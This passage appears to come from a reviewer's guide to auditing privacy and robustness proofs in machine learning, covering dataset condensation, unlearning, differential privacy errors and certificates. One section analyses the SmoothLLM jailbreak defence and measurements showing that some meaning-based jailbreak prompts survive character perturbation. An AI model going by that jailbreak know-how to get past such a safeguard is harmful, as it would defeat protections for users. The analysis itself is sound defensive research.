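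In Zheng and Li's tests on CIFAR-10, the repair lowered accuracy. Ordinary distribution matching reached 59.7%, while the private version reached 52.7% with ε = 6.72 and 42.4% with ε = 1. Their private linear version reached about 26%, close to the 27% that Dong and colleagues had reported for their linear stand-in. Zheng and Li concede that DP-SGD may be more accurate, but they argue that a private dataset has other uses. For example, a hospital could release it once, and other people could train any number of models on it without weakening the guarantee.

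Zhao and Zhang's results are kinder to the original experiments than to the theorem. They tested distribution matching on mislabelled images, again allowing the attacker to wrongly flag 0.1% of absent records:

| Starting images | Accuracy | Present records identified |
|---|---|---|
| Private photographs | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Random noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Public photographs | 75.0% | 0.18% |

Almost all the leakage in the first row came from photographs used as starting images. The attack identified 89% of those and 0.16% of the others. Dong and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that condensation from noise resists current attacks, though accuracy is about 12 percentage points lower than with condensation from private photographs. They could have presented this as a useful heuristic result.

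Even a low score can be misleading. The attack identified only 1.5% of present records for another condensation method, which started from private photographs, but the synthetic images looked almost the same as the private ones, so anyone who saw them could learn what the private photographs looked like without a membership attack. Zhao and Zhang also found that DP-SGD balanced privacy, accuracy and training time better overall than any of the synthetic-data methods they tested.

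Later work on condensation is more careful about the distinction. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) warns against confusing resistance to membership attacks with a formal guarantee, and says it does not claim that condensation alone provides provable privacy.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile prompt

An assumption can also restrict the attacker to cases that the defence already handles. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a jailbreak defence that works with any language model. The defence makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each copy and collects the model's answers. If most of the answers are harmless, it returns one of the harmless ones.

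The guarantee depends on an assumption called k-instability. A harmful prompt contains some text that the attacker has added, and the prompt is k-unstable if it stops working exactly when k or more characters of that text change. Let α be the chance that one altered copy produces a harmless answer. Under the assumption, α is simply the chance that at least k characters of the attacker's text change, which follows from counting. The chance that the defence succeeds is then

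Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.9 and ten copies, this comes to about 99.99%.

SmoothLLM's theorem is useful for choosing how many copies to make and how many characters to change. But it assumes that attack prompts are fragile, meaning that they fail when altered, and the rest is arithmetic. Randomised smoothing for images, which inspired SmoothLLM, does not need this assumption. SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only to prompts already known to be fragile, and an attacker has no reason to use one of those.

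Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and say that their experiments support it. Small random changes in those experiments often cut the success rate of harmful prompts by more than a factor of ten, in some cases to below 1%. This is good evidence that the prompts were fragile, but the assumption requires a success rate of exactly zero.

The definition's quantifier is also too broad, because it covers *every* text of the same length that differs in at least k places, including other harmful texts that also work. If two such texts exist for the same request, neither is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues presumably had random changes in mind, but they did not include this in the definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the definition and the guarantee unchanged.

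### Replacing "never" with a measured rate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The success rate of harmful prompts fell quickly as more characters changed, then levelled off above zero. For one combination of model and prompt type, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

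which never drops below 1.3%, however large k is. Prompts that relied on their meaning, and not on an exact sequence of characters, generally kept a higher success rate.

They replaced k-instability with a weaker assumption: when at least k characters of the attacker's text change at random, the prompt still works with probability at most ε. (This ε has nothing to do with differential privacy.) Setting ε to 0 gives a guarantee like the original one. The new bound is

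α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[at least k characters of the attacker's text change]

In the paper's example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6, and the paper recommends ten copies.

This is a clear improvement, because people can measure ε and the definition now refers to random changes. But the theorem requires a value of ε for each prompt, and the fitted curve gives an average over many prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every prompt survives 5% of the changes. In that case, if each of the ten copies has enough changed characters, the vote fails about three times in a million. The same average could mean that 5% of prompts survive every change and the rest survive none. The vote would then fail for that 5% of prompts, and extra copies would not help.

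Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curve may not carry over to other models or types of prompt, and that users would need to refit it for each combination. They also assume the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies while the defence is running. Their tighter version of the bound uses the fitted curve for prompts with fewer than k changes. This version is an estimate rather than a bound, because a fitted curve runs through the middle of the data and the true success rate can be higher than it predicts.

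### What evidence each assumption needs

An assumption can be useful without being true of every system, but a paper needs to show that it is true of the system it studies. The type of assumption determines what a reviewer should request.

| Type of assumption | Example | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the result without the method | Trained models follow the exponential mechanism | The same theorem with the method removed, and proof that the algorithm itself supplies the randomness |
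| A simple system stands in for the real one | Linear features instead of a neural network | The accuracy and leakage of the simple system, and a proof for the real one of each property that the argument uses |
| It leaves out some records | The record was not a starting image | Separate results for the records left out |
| It limits the attacker's choices | Harmful prompts stop working after k changes | A reason why an attacker could not choose an input outside the limit |
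| It contains an unknown constant | A limit on how fast the loss can change | A value for the trained system, and the final bound as a number |
| It uses a measured rate | Altered prompts work at most 5% of the time | The spread across individual cases, with confidence intervals, and new measurements for each new system |
| It treats one threat as the only one | Membership inference is the only attack | A claim limited to that threat, including in the abstract |

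## Check what the attacker may see and choose: the case of unlearning

Many proofs about unlearning fix a list of records to delete and only then consider the randomness of training. Such a proof covers every possible list, but only if whoever chose the list knew nothing about how training turned out. In practice, people see a model before they ask for deletion, and sometimes they ask because of what they learned from it. A reviewer should put the events in order (training, publication, request, update) and check that the proof lets each choice depend on everything the person making it could have seen.

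### Why SISA's guarantee is exact

SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, is a widely used unlearning method from Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer randomly divides the training data into groups called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by majority vote. When someone asks the developer to delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. With ten equal shards, a deletion takes about a tenth as much computation as full retraining.

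If a developer rolls a die to assign each record to a shard, a later request to delete record 17 because its owner has moved abroad doesn't depend on the rolls. The remaining records are therefore distributed across the shards as if the developer had rolled again for each one. Every model has also been trained from scratch on its current shard, so the collection of models has the same distribution as full retraining would give. This is certified unlearning with ε = 0 and δ = 0. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a close variant of SISA, and the proof works for any kind of model, including deep networks.

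It does not work if the requests depend on the rolls. Someone who rolls 100 dice and removes every six is left with no sixes, but rerolling the remaining dice would produce some.

### Two copies and three shards

Gupta and colleagues built a counterexample from this idea. Their dataset contains two copies of each example. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for any example in its shard and a blank for anything else.

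With three shards, the two copies of an example land in different shards two-thirds of the time. Two of the three models then output the correct label, so the vote is correct. If both copies land in the same shard, only one model outputs the label, and the blank outputs of the other two outvote it. The ensemble is therefore right on about two-thirds of the training examples.

The attacker queries the ensemble on every training example and requests the deletion of all those the ensemble predicts correctly. The remaining examples are those whose copies share a shard, and the ensemble is wrong on all of them. Full retraining would spread the copies across shards again and restore accuracy to about two-thirds.

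If the dataset has 300 distinct examples, about 100 pairs remain. After unlearning, the ensemble is certain to be wrong on all of them, but after retraining it would be wrong on all of them only if every pair landed together, which has a probability of (1/3)^100, or about 2 × 10^−48. Leaving δ aside, ε would have to be at least about 110. A larger dataset requires a larger ε, so no fixed value is enough. The attacker needs to see only the final votes, not the individual models.

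Lookup tables and duplicated data are artificial, so Gupta and colleagues also tried a milder version with 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. Each model copied the label of the nearest training image, if one was close enough, and the ensemble was about 91% accurate on new images. Deleting 200 or more correctly classified images gave a detectably different result from retraining. But they searched for the accuracy cutoff that showed the largest difference, which may overstate the result's statistical significance.

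Deletion requests can depend on the model even when nobody is malicious. Gupta and colleagues give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies a particular group of people in the training data. Members of that group then ask for deletion.

### The test on neural networks

Gupta and colleagues next attacked SISA applied to ordinary neural networks, this time assuming that the developer publishes each shard's model. Networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on. The attacker therefore guesses that a record belongs to the shard whose model gives its correct label the highest confidence, and deletes the records it guesses are in the first half of the shards. If the guesses are better than chance, those shards lose more data than the others and their models get worse.

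The test statistic is 1 if the targeted models are less accurate on average than the others, and 0 otherwise. After full retraining, the targeted shards would be no different from the rest, so the statistic would average 0.5. The table shows results from 300 trials per setting. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Data | Shards | Records matched to the right shard | Average of the statistic (95% interval) |
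|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 0.890–0.952 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 0.947–0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 0.819–0.899 |
| FashionMNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 0.976–0.999 |
| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 0.849–0.922 |
| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 0.927–0.976 |

All six intervals are far above 0.5. The attacker could get this result even with poor guesses. On MNIST with six shards, 20.1% of the guesses were right, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

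These results refute a claim of ε = 0, but they reveal little about how large the true ε is. Gupta and colleagues use a one-sided definition, in which no outcome may be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. An outcome that happens half the time after retraining can be at most twice as likely after unlearning, so this statistic could never establish an ε above ln 2, or about 0.69. The lookup tables provide the evidence that the failure can be unlimited.

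### A repair with impractical constants

Differential privacy normally hides the records, but the repair uses it to hide the random choices that assigned records to shards. If the published answers reveal almost nothing about those choices, requests based on the answers can't depend much on the choices either. This is close to the situation in which the original proof works.

In practice, the developer adds randomness to each majority vote and tracks how much the answers have revealed. When the total reaches a limit, the developer retrains everything with new shards. If the limit is a privacy parameter of 0.5 with δ = 0.00001, and each answer uses 0.01, the formula in the paper allows 27 answers before full retraining.

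The guarantee is also weak. For a total privacy parameter η and k shards, and ignoring terms that involve δ, the theorem gives an unlearning ε of order η²k and a failure probability of order exp(−η²k/2). Reducing the failure probability to about 1% requires η²k to be about 9.2, so ε is then 9.2 times an unstated constant. Unless that constant is well below 1, the guarantee is about as weak as the ε = 8 that private training often offers. Gupta and colleagues say their constants are such that "in most realistic settings they will not give useful parameters".

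They also tried adding some noise during training, though far less than the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, this lowered the interval to 0.490–0.603, which includes 0.5, and accuracy after deletion fell from 50.7% to 45.5%. The noise is a promising heuristic, but nobody had redesigned the attack to cope with it.

This problem doesn't affect unlearning methods that are deterministic or that draw their random noise only after a request arrives, because the person making the request cannot have learned anything about the randomness. Gupta and colleagues put the method of Guo and colleagues in this group. Reviewers can therefore ask when the algorithm drew the randomness that the proof relies on, and what it has published since.

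Non-adaptive definitions are still popular, according to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026). *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) deliberately weakens the attacker, who can obtain at most the data that the system keeps for learning and unlearning. A system that stores less then has less to protect, and the paper gives an exact algorithm for linear classification. This approach is reasonable if the paper states the limit openly, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who gets the remaining records elsewhere.

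### A deleted record can survive in other people's choices

A definition of unlearning that allows adaptive requests may still not protect anyone. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record.

In their example, the model is the sum of the records. The database is either {−2, −1, 2}, with a sum of −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with a sum of 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. The first database becomes {2}, with a sum of 2, and the second becomes {−2}, with a sum of −2. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the final sum, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. The algorithm did exactly what retraining would have done, but the deleted record could still be inferred because it had affected which other records were deleted.

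Chourasia and Shah extend this to an algorithm that satisfies the adaptive definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. From a single model released after the deletion at step i, an attacker can identify the deleted record with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is over 99% for the tenth request. The attacker designs the rule that generates the requests but never sees the requests or the earlier models. That combination is odd, but a weaker version seems realistic. If a model exposes one member of a group and the other members then have their data deleted, the gap in the remaining data may reveal which group that person belonged to.

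The usual definition has a second flaw, which applies even when deletion requests are fixed in advance. It limits what one release reveals, but a system may keep hidden partial results to speed up later deletions. If these still contain traces of a deleted record, each release can leak a little without exceeding the limit, and an attacker who sees enough releases can recover the record. A reviewer should ask what the system stores after a deletion and whether ε covers one release or all of them.

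The definition also rejects some methods that delete data perfectly. An algorithm that always returns the same untrained model reveals nothing about anyone, but it fails the definition because its output is very different from a retrained model.

Chourasia and Shah propose comparing the unlearned model with one produced without the deleted record or any request that the record influenced. They also forbid hidden stored state. They prove that meeting this standard against adaptive requests requires some privacy for the remaining records, because otherwise those records can influence which records are deleted.

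### Deletion can expose the people who stay

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in that definition too. Suppose an algorithm first publishes a random string of bits, z. When someone deletes a record x, it publishes z with its bits flipped wherever x has a 1. Each release on its own is completely random, so the algorithm satisfies a definition that considers releases one at a time. But anyone who compares the two releases can read off x.

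Their main concern is people who never asked for deletion. For example, a system holds five salaries of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand and publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, deletes her record. With an even number of records, the system publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is now 40. Alice has learned someone else's salary by deleting her own, and perfect retraining would have given the same answer.

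An exact median was arguably never private, so Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy, but not safely when deletions are allowed. The dataset contains ordinary records and markers. The number of markers determines which batch of questions the algorithm must answer about the ordinary records, such as roughly how many belong to a certain set. An attacker who owns the markers deletes them one at a time, so the algorithm ends up answering every batch. Together, the approximate answers are enough to reconstruct almost all the ordinary records.

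The number of markers must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. Any algorithm that answers accurately after each deletion is vulnerable, including one that retrains perfectly. The private version that runs once uses a much larger δ than usual, and with a smaller δ the attacker needs more markers. The theorem shows that a definition based on imitating retraining cannot rule out this leak. It does not show that ordinary classifiers leak in this way, because nobody would choose this task in practice.

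Cohen and colleagues call a system "undeleted-safe" if an attacker could work out everything it publishes after deletions using only the first release and the deleted records. For example, a system meets this definition if it publishes a noisy total once and then subtracts each deleted value exactly. The later totals reveal nothing more about the people who stay, but comparing the totals before and after a deletion reveals the value of the person who left. A paper that promises "privacy after deletion" therefore needs to specify whose privacy it means.

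### What certified methods assume about deep networks

Even a suitable definition is useful only if a proof applies to the networks people train. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, list the assumptions behind earlier methods:

| Assumption | Meaning | Difficulty for deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | The error surface has no separate valleys | Deep networks have non-convex error surfaces |
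| Smoothness | The slope of the error surface changes gradually | Excludes networks with non-smooth components, and most methods need to know the limit on the rate of change |
| A unique minimum | One setting of the parameters is best | Excludes virtually all practical networks |
| Known curvature at the minimum | The developer knows how sharply the surface bends in its flattest direction | One method needs this value at the unique best model |

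Methods for non-convex problems still assume smoothness. For instance, Chourasia and Shah's own guarantee for non-convex models requires smoothness and limits on the size and slope of the loss.

Koloskova and colleagues remove all four. Their main method shrinks the trained model's parameters if their length exceeds a limit C₀. It then continues training on the remaining data, limiting the length of each gradient to C₁ and adding random noise at every step. The guarantee comes from the limits and the noise, so it does not depend on the shape of the error surface. The proof covers requests that do not depend on earlier models, and it does not account for rounding error.

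The simplest version of the theorem sets the variance of the noise at

σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

where γ is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 100 steps, σ is at least 1.02 times C₀. Each individual parameter therefore receives noise about as large as the length allowed for all the parameters together. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice and report better results than existing baselines.

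The noise can still ruin the model's accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to a small image model trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further steps of ordinary training.

### Why a proof cannot ignore how the model was trained

After-the-fact unlearning works on a finished model without reference to the algorithm that trained it. Gunn (2026) proves in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that such a method can do no better than retraining if it has a certificate valid for every training algorithm.

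The proof uses a trick. Take any training algorithm and modify it so that it returns a blank model whenever the data includes one particular record, say a photograph of a teapot. A certificate valid for every training algorithm must also hold for this one. Now consider two cases:

- The data does not include the teapot. Training produces a good model, and the method removes some records from it.
- The data also includes the teapot. Training produces a blank model, and the method removes the same records and the teapot.

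The remaining data is identical in both cases, so the certificate requires the two results to be almost indistinguishable. But the method had only a blank model in the second case, so it must produce equally good results without the trained model. Gunn calls this "re-training in disguise".

Dolgova and Stich make a similar argument about the number of steps. If the guarantee holds for any starting model, it also holds for a random one. A method that quickly produced an accurate model from the trained network would do nearly as well from random parameters, so it would be a faster way to retrain. The argument assumes that slightly lowering the required accuracy does not make retraining much faster.

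Neither result makes certified unlearning impossible. A proof can use facts about how the model was trained, but someone then has to establish those facts. Dolgova and Stich add noise to one block of parameters at a time and replace the worst-case limit C₀ with a bound on the distance between the trained model and a retrained one. This greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. But measuring the distance directly would require the retraining that the method is meant to avoid, so they estimate it. The certificate holds only if the estimate is large enough.

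Gunn suggests a different assumption, called stability, which limits how strongly a model's output responds to changes in the training data. This assumption supports a method for predicting what a model would have answered had it been trained without certain records, though Gunn cautions that such predictions do not completely solve unlearning. The only test so far used microgpt, a very small language model trained on a list of names.

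Like a robustness certificate, an unlearning certificate can be valid for a useless model. Koloskova and colleagues' definition requires the unlearned model to resemble the output of some algorithm that never used the deleted data, and a method that replaces every model with random noise would satisfy this. Reviewers should ask for the accuracy at the certified ε and the accuracy that retraining reaches with the same compute.

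Claims that a method has removed knowledge from a language model have often failed to hold up. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) reviewed 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards. In their own experiments on images and text, they found that the forgetting was often shallow and reversible.

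## Check the proof by hand, with a language model and with a proof assistant

A theorem can concern the right property, assume the right attacker and still be false. Few reviewers have time to verify every line of a long proof, but several published privacy proofs contained errors that a reader could have found in minutes with a pencil. Four quick checks find many of them:

- Compare the units. Both sides of an equation should describe the same kind of thing, so a probability should not equal a label.
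- Try extreme values, such as an attacker who changes nothing or a dataset with one record.
- Find every bound on a distance and check which kind of distance it limits.
- Choose two specific inputs, put them through the formula and see whether the claim holds.

### ADePT and the wrong kind of distance

*ADePT* (2021), by Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy of Amazon Alexa, describes a system that rewrites people's sentences to protect their privacy. The paper says it proves that the system satisfies local differential privacy, in which each person's data is randomised before anyone collects it and any two sentences count as neighbours. Someone who reads the rewritten text should not be able to tell whether the original asked for a flight from Tacoma or from Phoenix.

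The system turns a sentence into a vector of n numbers. If the vector is longer than a limit C, the system shrinks it to length C. After this step, the largest possible distance between the vectors of two sentences is called the sensitivity. The system then adds random noise from the Laplace distribution to each number, in an amount that has to match the sensitivity, and turns the result back into text.

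Distance can mean several things here. The ℓ2 distance is the length of a straight line between two points. The ℓ1 distance adds up the differences in each coordinate, like the length of a walk along a city's street grid. For Laplace noise scaled to a sensitivity of Δ, swapping sentence x for sentence y changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most

exp(ε · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₁ / Δ)

where f(x) and f(y) are the shrunken vectors and the small 1 marks the ℓ1 distance. The factor stays below exp(ε) only if Δ is at least the largest ℓ1 distance. ADePT limits the ℓ2 length of each vector to C, and its proof then states that the ℓ1 distance between two vectors is at most 2C. That is true of the ℓ2 distance, but the ℓ1 distance can be much larger.

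Suppose two vectors have 32 numbers each. Every number in the first is C/√32, or about 0.177C, and the second vector is the negative of the first. Both have an ℓ2 length of exactly C, so the system leaves them unchanged. They differ by 0.354C in each coordinate, so the ℓ1 distance between them is about 11.3C, or 5.7 times the claimed maximum. If the paper claims ε = 1, the true ε is about 5.7, and the probability of an output can change by a factor of 286 instead of 2.7.

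*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) found this error and proved that the correct sensitivity is 2C√n. Its counterexample needs only two dimensions. The vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) are both within the length limit, but the ℓ1 distance between them is 8C/3. Checking the units would also have raised a question, because the noise formula contains a symbol that elsewhere stands for the decoded text, which has a different number of dimensions.

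Habernal generated 10,000 random vectors and found that, with 32 dimensions, almost every pair was more than 2C apart. The conclusion that ADePT "is not differentially private" is a little too strong, because the same noise does satisfy differential privacy with an ε √n times the claimed value, where n is the number of dimensions. The ADePT paper does not give n, but it typically ranges from 32 to 1,024. A claimed ε of 1 would then really be between 5.7 and 32, and an ε of 32 offers almost no protection.

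The two simple repairs are to limit the ℓ1 length or to add √n times as much noise, and both should make the rewritten text less useful. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) adopted the corrected sensitivity. It also points out that the textbook formula for another type of noise, the Gaussian, is valid only when ε is below 1, so reviewers should check that an experiment's ε is within the range the theorem covers.

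Correcting the formula alone would not have made ADePT private. The proof covered only the rewriting stage, but *DP-Rewrite* (2022) found that the system had memorised some of its input during an earlier training stage, which used the private texts without adding noise.

### Six versions of one algorithm

The sparse vector technique answers a long series of questions about a private dataset when only a few of the answers matter. The analyst learns only whether each answer is above or below a threshold. The algorithm adds noise to the threshold once, adds fresh noise to each answer, and reports "above" or "below". It stops after c reports of "above". The privacy loss does not grow with the number of "below" reports.

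The argument for this is short. Suppose that adding one record changes each answer by at most Δ. If the noisy threshold also rises by Δ, every "below" is at least as likely as it was before. Raising the threshold by Δ adds a fixed amount to the privacy loss, however many "below" reports there are. Reports of "above" need their own noise, which must grow with c.

*Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) compared six versions of the technique: its own, one from a 2014 textbook, one from 2011 lecture notes and three from papers on data mining and publishing. All six were claimed to satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε.

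| Version | Main difference from the version by Lyu and colleagues | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | None | ε |
| 2014 textbook | Redraws the threshold noise after each "above" | ε |
| 2011 lecture notes | Reports the noisy answer instead of "above" | None for any finite ε |
| 2014, finding frequent combinations of items | Noise on the answers does not grow with c | (1 + 6c)ε/4 |
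| 2014, choosing features for a classifier | No noise on the answers and no limit on "above" | None for any finite ε |
| 2015, publishing data with many attributes | Noise does not grow with c, and there is no limit on "above" | None for any finite ε |

The version for frequent combinations uses only counting questions, for which the guarantee improves to (1 + 3c)ε/4. But c ranged from 50 to 400 in that application, so the true ε could still be about 38 to 300 times the claimed value.

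A two-question example refutes the version with no noise on the answers. The threshold is 0, and the true answers are 0 and 1 in dataset D, and 1 and 0 in its neighbour D′. For D, the output is "below, above" whenever the noise on the threshold is above 0 and no higher than 1, which has a probability of about 20% if the claimed ε is 1. For D′, the same output would require noise that is both above 1 and no higher than 0, which is impossible, so anyone who sees this output knows that the dataset was not D′.

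The proofs in the three flawed papers contain roughly the same mistake. A proof can raise the threshold to handle the reports of "below" or lower it to handle the reports of "above", but it cannot do both at once. These proofs handled the two kinds of report separately and multiplied the results, as if the average of a product were always the product of the averages. Suppose one event happens when the noise is positive and another when it is negative. Each has a probability of one half, and multiplying gives one quarter, but they can never happen together. A reviewer who sees a proof split an average this way should ask whether the two parts share any randomness.

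The lecture notes contain a different error. One line of the proof drops, without comment, the condition that a published answer must be above the noisy threshold. Because of this condition, publishing an answer reveals something about the threshold, and the reports of "below" then use up privacy budget.

Refutations can also be wrong. An earlier paper had claimed to prove that a general form of the flawed versions was not private for any finite ε. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the same argument would "refute" their own version, which they had proved private. The argument was therefore wrong, although its conclusion was right for the version in the last row of the table, which other researchers had refuted separately. Any proposed refutation is worth testing on an algorithm known to be correct. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) ran its software for finding violations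 on a correct version as well as the main incorrect ones, and the correct version passed.

These errors affected the papers' experiments too. Lyu and colleagues say that a correct version would have made the three data papers' results significantly less accurate, and that the reported trade-offs between privacy and accuracy are therefore invalid. The mistake in the lecture notes came from theoretical work and mattered less, because it could be corrected without changing the main results.

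### A margin that must vanish when nothing changes

Extreme values are especially useful for checking robustness certificates. One version of randomised smoothing classifies copies of the input with parts deleted, rather than noise added, and takes a vote. Levine and Feizi (2019) used it for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Each copy keeps only k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random.

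Suppose that an attacker changes r pixels. The chance that a copy contains none of them is

ρ = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. A copy that contains no changed pixels is the same as before the attack, so the classifier's vote is also the same. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − ρ, can change their votes. In the worst case, the winning label loses 1 − ρ of the vote and the runner-up gains 1 − ρ. If p₁ and p₂ are their original vote shares, the winner is certain to survive when

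p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − ρ)

If the attacker changes nothing, ρ is 1 and the right side is 0. The condition then requires only that the winner have a positive lead, which is obviously correct.

It is easy to write 1 − 2ρ instead of 2 − 2ρ when expanding the bracket. With no change to the input, the condition would then require a lead greater than −1, which almost any label satisfies, including one that is losing the vote. Checking the case where every copy contains a changed pixel would not reveal the mistake. In that case ρ is 0, so the correct condition requires a lead above 2 and the incorrect one requires a lead above 1. Both are impossible, so both formulas correctly certify nothing.

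In between, the mistake would produce false certificates. Suppose an input has ten parts, each copy keeps five, and an attacker changes one part. Half of the copies contain the changed part, so ρ = 0.5. The incorrect formula certifies any label with a positive lead, such as 60% against 40%. But if the classifier switches to the second label whenever it sees the changed part, and the original 60–40 split also held among the copies without that part, the first label gets only 30% of the vote and the certified answer is wrong. The correct formula requires a lead above 100%, so it certifies nothing.

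Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy of an MNIST image. If an attacker changes eight pixels, ρ is about 0.62, so the winning label needs a lead of about 76 percentage points, or 88% of the vote against 12%. At least half of the test images had a lead this large.

Nobody can classify every possible copy, so p₁ and p₂ are estimates from a random sample. A valid certificate uses a cautious low estimate for the winner and a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. A reviewer should check that a paper has not swapped them. The units check also finds a small slip in Levine and Feizi's paper, which writes "arg max", which gives a label, where the formula needs "max", which gives a probability. The slip doesn't affect the result, and the same is probably true of most errors that quick checks find.

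The proof assumes that the attacker replaces parts of the input. Inserting words into a prompt also changes its length and shifts every later word, so a certificate for text needs a separate argument to cover insertions.

### What the "corrected analysis" of DP-SGD corrects

In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) offer what their subtitle calls a "corrected analysis" of the standard method of private training. The correction concerns a division at the end of each training step and does not show that the original theorem is false.

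In each step, DP-SGD selects each record with probability q and computes the gradient for each selected record, which indicates how to change the model to fit that record better. It limits the length of each gradient, sums them and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The usual proof covers this noisy total, which most programs then divide by a batch size before updating the model.

Dividing by a number fixed in advance does not weaken the guarantee, because anyone with the noisy total could do the same. But some programs divide by the number of records they selected, and others by the expected number, which is Nq for a dataset of N records. Adding a record can change either number, and Wang and colleagues show that the usual bound for a single step may then be too optimistic.

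Suppose, for example, that q = 1 and that the two neighbouring datasets have four and five records. The program divides the noise by 4 in one case and by 5 in the other, so the noise is 20% smaller for the larger dataset. An attacker who knows the other records can subtract the expected gradients and measure the spread of the remaining noise. A single parameter reveals little, but a model with n parameters provides n measurements, so the relative error in the estimated spread is about 1/√(2n). For one of the models in the paper, with 1,485,217 parameters, that is 0.06%. The usual bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it cannot account for this leak.

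Wang and colleagues attacked four published training methods that divide in these ways, using datasets of four and five records and a single training step. In all four, the measured leak exceeded the claimed bound. The test takes too much computation to run on large datasets or over many steps. Their theory gives exact results only when q = 1. For smaller values of q, it gives a weaker guarantee than the usual analysis, which does not by itself prove that more information leaks.

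For larger datasets, the size of the effect depends on how the program rounds. With 59,999 records, adding one more changes Nq by only 0.0017%, far less than the 0.06% measurement error. An attacker who also knows which records the step used, and accepts a false positive rate of 50%, could correctly flag the extra record about 51.1% of the time. With q = 0.005, the usual bound allows at most 50.25%, so it is wrong for this attacker. The leak from one step is small, but it could add up over thousands of steps.

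Recent versions of Opacus, a widely used library from Meta, round Nq down to a whole number. Most added records then leave the divisor unchanged, and the paper proves that the usual bound is valid in those cases. With q = 0.005, the divisor changes only once every 200 records, but the change is much larger. Going from 59,999 to 60,000 records raises the divisor from 299 to 300, a 0.33% difference that is more than five times the measurement error. By the same calculation, a well-informed attacker could probably detect the extra record from a single step. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it is not enough that most pairs are safe.

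The problem goes away if the developer fixes the divisor before looking at the data. It also goes away for programs that divide by Nq if neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, since N then stays the same. A reviewer therefore needs to check which divisor the program uses and whether one person's record can change it.

### Language models as error finders

A reviewer can also ask a language model to look for errors, if the conference or journal allows it. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model lists objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and invalid proof steps. A second copy removes false alarms from the list and marks the mistakes that might change a result or mislead readers.

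They ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. For papers from NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices might explain only part of the increase. Of the mistakes it reported, 54% were in mathematics or formulas.

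To test the checker's accuracy, Bianchi and colleagues themselves examined 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. All 60 papers had at least one mistake that the checker had marked as potentially serious, so the rate may be different for other papers. The checker and the human reviewers often disagreed about which mistakes were serious. The reviewers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those the same way.

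They also inserted 90 errors into copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics, where it found 66.7%. If these rates apply to the whole collection, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper, compared with the 4.7 the checker reported. Most of the mistakes are minor, and the average is little help in judging whether a particular theorem is true.

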